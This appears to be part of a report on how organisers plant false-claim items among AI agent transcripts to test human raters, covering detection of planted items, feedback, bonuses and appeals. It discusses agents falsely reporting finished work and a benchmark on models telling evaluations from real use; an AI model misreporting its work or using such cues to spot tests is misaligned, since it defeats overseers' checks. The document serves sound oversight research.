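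Xu and Malkin found that disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but also lowered the quality of the answers. An organiser may do better to state a clear rule about AI use, or to give every rater the same approved model. If raters use an approved model, the score measures the rater and the model together, and the organiser can compare it with the model's own score to see whether the rater adds anything.

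### Testing whether planted items look different

An organiser can check planted items for surface cues before and during use. The tests below are inferred from the evidence above, and nobody appears to have tried them together in an agent-rating queue.

A simple first check is to train a classifier to tell planted transcripts from live ones, much as OpenAI did with edited and unedited code when it built CriticGPT. With 200 of each, a score of 0.5, which is chance level, has a margin of error of about 0.06. A score of 0.9 would show that the two sets differ, and the organiser could often tell what to fix from the words or actions that best separate them. A score near 0.5 would not rule out a difference, because raters may notice things the classifier can't use, such as an item number out of sequence or a customer who mentions a product that the company has withdrawn.

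The planted and ordinary items must be otherwise similar, or the classifier will learn an irrelevant difference between them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use, has such a difference. It contains 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 real ones. About 76% of the evaluation transcripts are chats, but only 56% of the real ones are, and most of the others are coding sessions. A model could beat chance on the whole set by calling every chat an evaluation. An organiser should therefore compare planted airline items with ordinary airline items, and keep all runs of the same task in either the training set or the test set.

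If the classifier succeeds, the cause may be the task or the agent's environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates the two by including transcripts of the coding agent Claude Code doing real work for the institute's staff. An organiser can do something similar by running tasks from the live queue in the test environment. If the classifier can still pick out those runs, the environment is the cause; otherwise, the cause is more likely the invented tasks.

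Comparing old and fresh sources shows whether such differences affect ratings. Suppose raters catch 85% of false claims from an old public benchmark and 70% from fresh runs of the live agent, with 200 judgments of each and no item that any rater has seen before. The 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is probably real. Raters may recognise the old items by how they look and check them more carefully, or the old items may be easier.

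To separate these explanations, the organiser can give the old and fresh items to another group of raters and tell them that every item is a test. These raters then have no reason to check the old items more carefully than the fresh ones. If the gap disappears, recognition probably caused it. If it remains at about 15 points, the old items are probably easier, and weighting by difficulty is a better remedy than hiding their origin.

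### Testing whether raters guess the verdict

The organiser can measure how much the final report reveals by showing only the customer's request and that report to people who don't work on the queue, and asking them whether the claim is true. Suppose they reject 45% of the planted false claims and 20% of the controls. With 100 judgments of each kind, that gap of 25 percentage points has a margin of about 13 points, so it shows that the reports contain information about the verdict. If raters with the full transcript achieve a gap of 65 points, more than a third of that gap would be achievable without opening a tool output.

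That result would not prove that raters guess this way. It also would not prove that the planted items are unrealistic, because live reports may contain the same information. The organiser can check by repeating the test on live claims that experts have audited. If the gap is also about 25 points, the cue is natural and there is no reason to remove it. If the gap is close to zero, the planted reports give away more than live ones do.

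The organiser can test whether raters use a cue by adding control items that look suspicious but are true. The organiser takes a successful run and prepares two versions of its final report, one plain and one that insists three times that everything is "successfully" done. Both are true, and each rater sees only one. Suppose raters judge each version 100 times and reject 10% of the plain versions and 35% of the insistent ones. The difference is 25 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Since the two versions differ only in wording, this would show that the wording leads raters to reject true claims.

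The same method works for other cues, such as an unusually short run. The organiser should also plant some false claims with modest, slightly hesitant reports. If raters catch far fewer of those than of the confident ones, the ordinary hit rate depends partly on tone. If the planted items include both true and false claims in each tone, raters can't use tone to guess the planted verdicts.

### Testing whether raters looked at the evidence

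Rating software can log which tool outputs a rater opens only if it keeps them folded until the rater clicks. Suppose a rater rejects 80 of 100 planted false claims, 24 of them without opening any output that contradicts the claim. The rater guessed those 24 verdicts, recognised the items or learned the answers elsewhere. Removing them, as in the earlier correction for recognised items, leaves 56 rejections among 76 items, a hit rate of about 74%.

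Not opening an output is strong evidence that the rater did not check the claim, provided that the organiser has listed every place where the contradiction appears. Opening it is weaker evidence that the rater did check, because a person can click without reading. If the agent never sent a command, no single output contradicts the claim, so the organiser has to use the log to see whether the rater went through the whole list of actions.

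As with rating times, a large difference in a rater's behaviour between planted and live work is a warning sign. A rater who opens nine outputs in the average planted transcript and two in similar live ones is probably recognising the planted ones. In *Security Protection and Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2022), Pei and Yue recommend recording behaviour for each small unit of work, because some workers are careful with one part of a job and careless with another. When workers labelled the emotion in each line of a dialogue, Pei and Yue flagged a label as suspicious if the worker had spent too little time on the line, had not clicked or typed, or had never selected any of the answer buttons.

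The organiser can also require raters to cite the step that decided their verdict. Someone who rejects a claim because it sounds too confident will struggle to do this. In a transcript of 50 steps with one contradicting output, a random citation would be right only 2% of the time. If a rater catches 80% of the planted false claims but gives sound evidence for only half of those catches, the rater could justify rejecting at most 40% of the false claims. Any sound evidence should count, and if the agent never ran a command, the rater can cite the range of steps searched.

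The requirement to cite a step must apply to live items and to approvals too. Requiring a citation only on planted items would reveal which ones they were, and requiring one only for rejections would make approving the easier choice. The requirement will probably make raters check more, so the resulting hit rate applies only while it stays in place. A sound citation proves that someone or something found the evidence, but not that the rater did, because a rater who uses an AI model can ask it for the step number too.

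## What should follow when a rater catches or misses a planted item?

After a rater judges a planted item, the organiser can record the result without telling the rater, show the rater the right answer, retrain the rater, or change the rater's pay or access to work. Each choice affects how hard raters work, what they learn and how long the planted items stay secret.

| Use of the result | Effort | Learning | Secrecy |
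|---|---|---|---|
| Silent scoring | Depends on whether raters believe that some items are tests | None | The result gives nothing away |
| Immediate feedback | Reminds raters that someone is checking | Raters see their mistake while they still remember the transcript | Reveals the item at once |
| Retraining | May renew effort for a while | Raters can study many failures with explanations | Reveals only the training items, if the organiser keeps them separate |
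| Pay or removal | Probably the strongest effect, if raters understand the rules | Little, unless an explanation comes with it | Reveals an item if the rater can trace a deduction to it |

Airports tell screeners the result immediately. Hofer and Schwaninger describe a message that appears when a screener detects a projected threat image, misses one, or raises an alarm when the system has projected nothing. The message reveals little about later tests, because the same knife can appear in a different bag and the screener still has to find it. But a planted transcript stays the same, so a rater who has been told the answer can recognize the transcript the next time it appears and answer without checking the claim.

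On Appen, workers who miss a test question normally see the right answer and a written reason for it. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes an optional "Hide Answer" setting, which keeps workers from finding out that the question was a test. Appen suggests this setting for organisers who worry that workers share questions, but notes that workers then learn nothing from the answer.

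Retraining can look more effective than it is. In the earlier example, about ten raters who truly catch 80% of planted items score below 75% on a set of 20 by chance. If the organiser retrains them, their average will rise from 67% on that set to about 80% on the next, even if the retraining taught them nothing. To measure the real effect, the organiser can retrain a random half of the low scorers first and compare the two halves on new items.

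### Feedback in an image-labelling study

The most detailed evidence on feedback comes from Amazon's experiments in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*. Workers on Mechanical Turk were asked to draw a box around every face in 140 photographs, each containing 1 to 14 faces. The researchers measured accuracy as the average overlap between the workers' boxes and the correct ones, counting a missed face as zero. Accuracy fell as the number of faces rose.

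One study compared the usual way of running such a job with several standard methods for improving quality, including visible gold, in which workers see the right answer after they submit a gold question.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Usual set-up: flat rates and no feedback | 73.7% |
| Visible gold on one image in five | 75.5% |
| Smaller jobs of up to three faces, which other workers had marked | 71.7% |
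| Pay set in advance by the number of faces | 69.1% |
| Smaller jobs, with the faces marked from the answer key | 67.5% |
| Low base pay, plus a bonus for each correctly labelled face | 59.5% |
| Workers adding to and correcting each other's boxes in turn | 55.6% |

Only visible gold improved on the usual set-up. After each gold image, workers saw how many faces they had missed, how many of their boxes matched no face, and the correct boxes next to their own. They couldn't tell in advance which images were gold.

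A second round compared feedback schedules. Giving feedback only at the start produced the same average of 75.5%, but accuracy declined as people kept working, while it stayed steady with regular feedback. A mixed schedule gave feedback on images 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, then on one image in 20 after the first 50. It averaged 75.7% and needed 11 gold images in the first 100 instead of 20.

The final version reached 79.3%, a relative improvement of 7.5% over the usual set-up. It added a banner with the worker's running score, bonuses for high accuracy, and another gold image straight after a failure. It also blocked workers who failed three gold images in a row and had a low average.

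These results don't show how much feedback achieves alone. In the ordinary visible-gold version, the researchers also warned workers that they could lose future tasks if their results were poor. The final version could have raised the average partly by removing careless workers, and many people in the visible-gold groups left after a few images. The initial gain was under 2 points, and only 24 people worked in the usual set-up, so differences between the groups of workers may explain some of that gain.

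### Would feedback help with long transcripts?

Transcripts and crowded photographs pose a similar problem, because people have to search them without knowing how much there is to find. The final version of visible gold helped most on the photographs with the most faces, so it may also help with long transcripts.

But the face labellers got feedback much more often. They spent just under three minutes on each image and got feedback on one in five, or about four times an hour. A rater who spends ten minutes on each transcript, with 5% of them planted, would get feedback about once every three hours, and half of that feedback might be about controls.

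Each correction may also teach a transcript rater less than it teaches someone searching photographs. A person who missed a small face can look more carefully for small faces in the next photograph, but a rater who failed to notice that the agent never sent a command may learn little about spotting a misread fare. Feedback will therefore probably improve transcript rating more slowly, if at all, but nobody appears to have tested this.

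If an organiser gives feedback, it should identify the step that contradicts the claim, or the part of the record where a command is missing. Telling raters only that they were wrong may just teach them to reject more often. Raters who wrongly reject a control should also see the evidence that the agent did the work.

### Why a longer test improves a bonus slowly

An organiser can also try to get raters to put in more effort by paying for good results. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* models this for annotators who choose the better of two AI answers. In the model, a company can't observe how carefully an annotator works, so it estimates this from *n* golden questions and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a test. The annotator knows the rules and weighs the chance of the bonus against the effort of earning it.

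If the annotator always works at the same level, safely above the pass mark, the chance of losing the bonus through bad luck falls exponentially as the test length *n* grows, because the estimate becomes more accurate. But a longer test also makes it safer to work a little less, so the annotator can ease off towards the pass mark. The chance of failing then stays much higher than it would with constant effort.

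The simplest version of the model explains the slower rate. Each golden question measures the annotator's effort with a random error of standard deviation 1, so the error in the average over *n* questions is about 1/√*n*. Let *d* be the distance between the annotator's effort and the pass mark.

1. A little extra effort raises the expected bonus in proportion to √*n* × e^(−*nd*²/2). Extra effort pays well near the pass mark and hardly at all far above it.
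2. The annotator eases off until this gain equals the cost of the extra effort, which doesn't depend on *n*. For large *n*, that happens when *d* is about √(log *n* / *n*).
3. The annotator is then only about √(log *n*) standard errors above the mark. The chance of falling below it through bad luck is of order 1/√(*n* log *n*).

If the chance of failing were 10% with 25 questions, this rate would reduce it to about 4% with 100. If effort were fixed and the rate were purely exponential, the chance would fall to 0.01%.

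The company can also keep the annotator's effort at the level it wants by moving the pass mark closer to that level as the test gets longer. The chance of failing then falls at the same slow rate. This costs the company money because annotators dislike risk and want higher pay if they might lose the bonus even after doing the agreed work.

Pay that rises gradually with the score works better in this model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the cost of not observing effort then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of questions, so four times as many questions would cut it to a quarter. This is the fastest rate any payment rule can achieve, unless annotators can choose only a few fixed levels of effort, such as checking everything or nothing. The cost can then shrink exponentially. Transcript raters can also skim, so the slower rates are probably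 more realistic for them.

These formulas describe what happens as *n* becomes large, so they don't show how much a project loses with 20 planted items. They do suggest that an organiser should prefer a graded bonus to a single pass mark, especially since chance strongly affects scores from small sets.

Under this model, golden questions must have answers that are certain, because an annotator who gives the "wrong" answer to a debatable question may have thought about it carefully. They must also look like ordinary questions, because the company uses annotators' effort on golden questions to estimate their effort on the rest.

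To find questions whose answers were certain, the researchers used an AI model that predicts people's preferences and picked the questions it was most confident about. That would be a poor way to choose planted transcripts, because the false claims a model rejects most confidently are probably the most obvious ones. A state check can make the verdict certain even when the evidence is hard to find.

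### Golden questions against ordinary attention checks

The same researchers tested golden questions with 90 annotators on Prolific. Each annotator chose the safer answer in nine pairs of AI answers, two of which were tests. For 45 annotators, the tests were golden questions that looked like the rest. For the other 45, the same two questions included a line telling them which answer to select. Everyone knew that a bonus worth half the base pay depended on passing an attention check.

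| Type of test | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: passed both tests | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The larger gap suggests that golden questions better separate careful annotators from careless ones. But the difference between the gaps is only about 4 points, and with so few people and questions, its margin of error is at least 10 points.

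One of the instructed checks may also have failed careful annotators. The general instructions asked them to choose the safer answer, but the added line, as printed in the paper, told them to select advice on using social media to hurt a former partner. Someone who followed the general instructions would have failed the check. The experiment had no group without tests or a bonus, so it can't show whether either made annotators work harder.

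### Teaching raters without revealing the test

Raters learn from feedback to check claims, but they also learn which items were planted. They can then pass the verdicts on to colleagues and learn what planted items tend to look like. Immediate feedback therefore takes a lot of work if the organiser retires every item as soon as one rater learns its verdict. In the earlier project with 450 showings a week, verifying a new item for every showing would take 225 hours a week.

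Delaying feedback reduces this verification time. The organiser can show each item to ten raters during one week, explain all the week's items the following Monday, and then retire them. Verification then takes about 23 hours a week, as with any limit of ten showings. By Monday, raters will have forgotten many of the details, so the explanation should show the transcript again with the decisive evidence marked. The Amazon study used immediate feedback, so it doesn't show how much a delay would weaken learning.

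Using separate sets of items for teaching and scoring has even fewer drawbacks. Raters always get feedback on the teaching items but never on the scoring items. The organiser can reuse the teaching items with newcomers, and a leak does little harm because these items don't count towards anyone's score. Appen's settings already allow something similar, as organisers can reserve some questions for the entry quiz and hide the answers to others.

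The teaching set and the scoring set should cover the same kinds of failure but use different tasks. If both sets come from one old benchmark, raters may learn to recognise the benchmark, and their scores will then rise even if they haven't become better at checking.

The scoring set can also show whether feedback works. Suppose the organiser gives feedback on teaching items to 25 randomly chosen raters but not to another 25, and all 50 see three hidden false claims a week. After four weeks, each group has made 300 judgments of those claims. If the hit rates are 80% with feedback and 70% without, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points, so feedback probably helped. The organiser should also compare false-alarm rates, because feedback may have made raters more willing to reject any claim.

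### Why pay for catches needs controls

Rewarding raters for every planted false claim they catch also rewards them for rejecting everything. The table shows what four raters would earn from ten planted false claims and ten controls under two hypothetical schemes.

| Rater | False claims caught | Controls rejected | $5 per catch | $5 per catch, minus $5 per rejected control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
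| Checks carefully | 8 | 1 | $40 | $35 |
| Rejects everything | 10 | 10 | $50 | $0 |
| Rejects half at random | 5 | 5 | $25 | $0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

When only catches count, a rater can earn the most by rejecting everything without checking anything. Deductions for rejected controls remove that advantage, but they have to be larger when controls are scarce. With ten false claims and only two controls, rejecting everything would earn $40 under the second scheme, while a careful rater would average $39. Deducting $25 per rejected control would reduce the earnings from rejecting everything to zero and the careful rater's average to $35.

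Even the scheme with equal numbers can encourage too many rejections in live work. Half of the items that affect pay contain false claims, so an unsure rater does best by assuming that half of all claims are false. The share in live work may be 2%, or 49 true claims for every false one. In that case, if approving a false claim does ten times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the deduction for rejecting a true claim should be about five times the reward for catching a false one. The organiser can take deductions from a bonus, so that nobody loses ordinary wages, and pay for a catch only if the rater cites sound evidence.

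The Amazon study gives little reason to expect large gains from bonuses. Workers who could earn a bonus for accurate gold answers averaged 74.7%, while those who got a warning averaged 75.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Low base pay with a bonus for each correct face did much worse than flat rates. The researchers suggest that workers were unwilling to do extra work without guaranteed pay.

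Removing a rater can also create a lot of work for the organiser. Appen removes workers whose accuracy falls below a set threshold, discards their answers and has other people redo the work. If a transcript rater has judged 400 items, replacing those judgments would take about 67 hours at ten minutes each. An expert audit of some of the rater's live work would show whether the judgments need replacing, and would also protect raters who missed a few planted items through bad luck.

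### Wrong verdicts and appeals

Careful raters can lose pay or work because of wrong verdicts. At the 8% error rate in the earlier example, a rater who makes no mistakes has an 81% chance of at least one undeserved miss among 20 planted false claims, so a penalty for every miss would punish most such raters.

Raters can challenge a verdict only if they know about it. As the Amazon researchers point out, visible gold lets workers report a faulty answer that would go unnoticed in a hidden test. Appen lets workers contest a test question and give reasons. If the organiser then corrects or disables the question, the platform updates the scores of everyone who missed it, and workers removed because of the error can return. Appen also pauses a job automatically if too many people miss and contest the questions.

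Appen also advises organisers to review questions that many workers miss, even if nobody has complained. For planted transcripts, this means rechecking claims that several reliable raters approve, as recommended earlier.

Silent scoring can still allow appeals. Before the organiser cuts a rater's pay or removes them, the rater should see the missed items and the evidence for each verdict. Someone who didn't set the original verdict should decide any appeal, and the organiser should retire the items afterwards. If six misses led to the penalty and each takes half an hour to review, the process takes three hours and uses up six planted items. If an item turns out to be faulty, the organiser should also correct the scores of other raters who saw it.

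### What to tell raters

The organiser can tell raters that some items are planted without revealing which ones. Raters who don't know about planting have no reason to fear being caught, so keeping it secret weakens the deterrent. The annotators in the golden-questions experiment knew that there would be a check and that it would look like the other questions. Telling raters about planting could make some of them suspicious of every claim, which would show up as a higher false-alarm rate.

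Fairness is another reason to tell them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union, lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among the problems American data workers face. Dismissal is also a real threat. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI in their work, though not because of planted items.

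Disclosure matters more if the organiser also records which outputs raters open. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe about how Outlier monitors its workers, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*. Scale AI replied that it discloses its practices and that workers agree to them, and regulators had not found any wrongdoing by early November.

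The instructions should tell raters that some items in the queue are planted, and that these include both true and false claims. They should also explain what the software records, how the results affect pay and future work, and how to appeal. They don't need to say what share of the items is planted or where the planted items come from. If raters are told only about the false claims, they may conclude that rejecting a claim is always safer.
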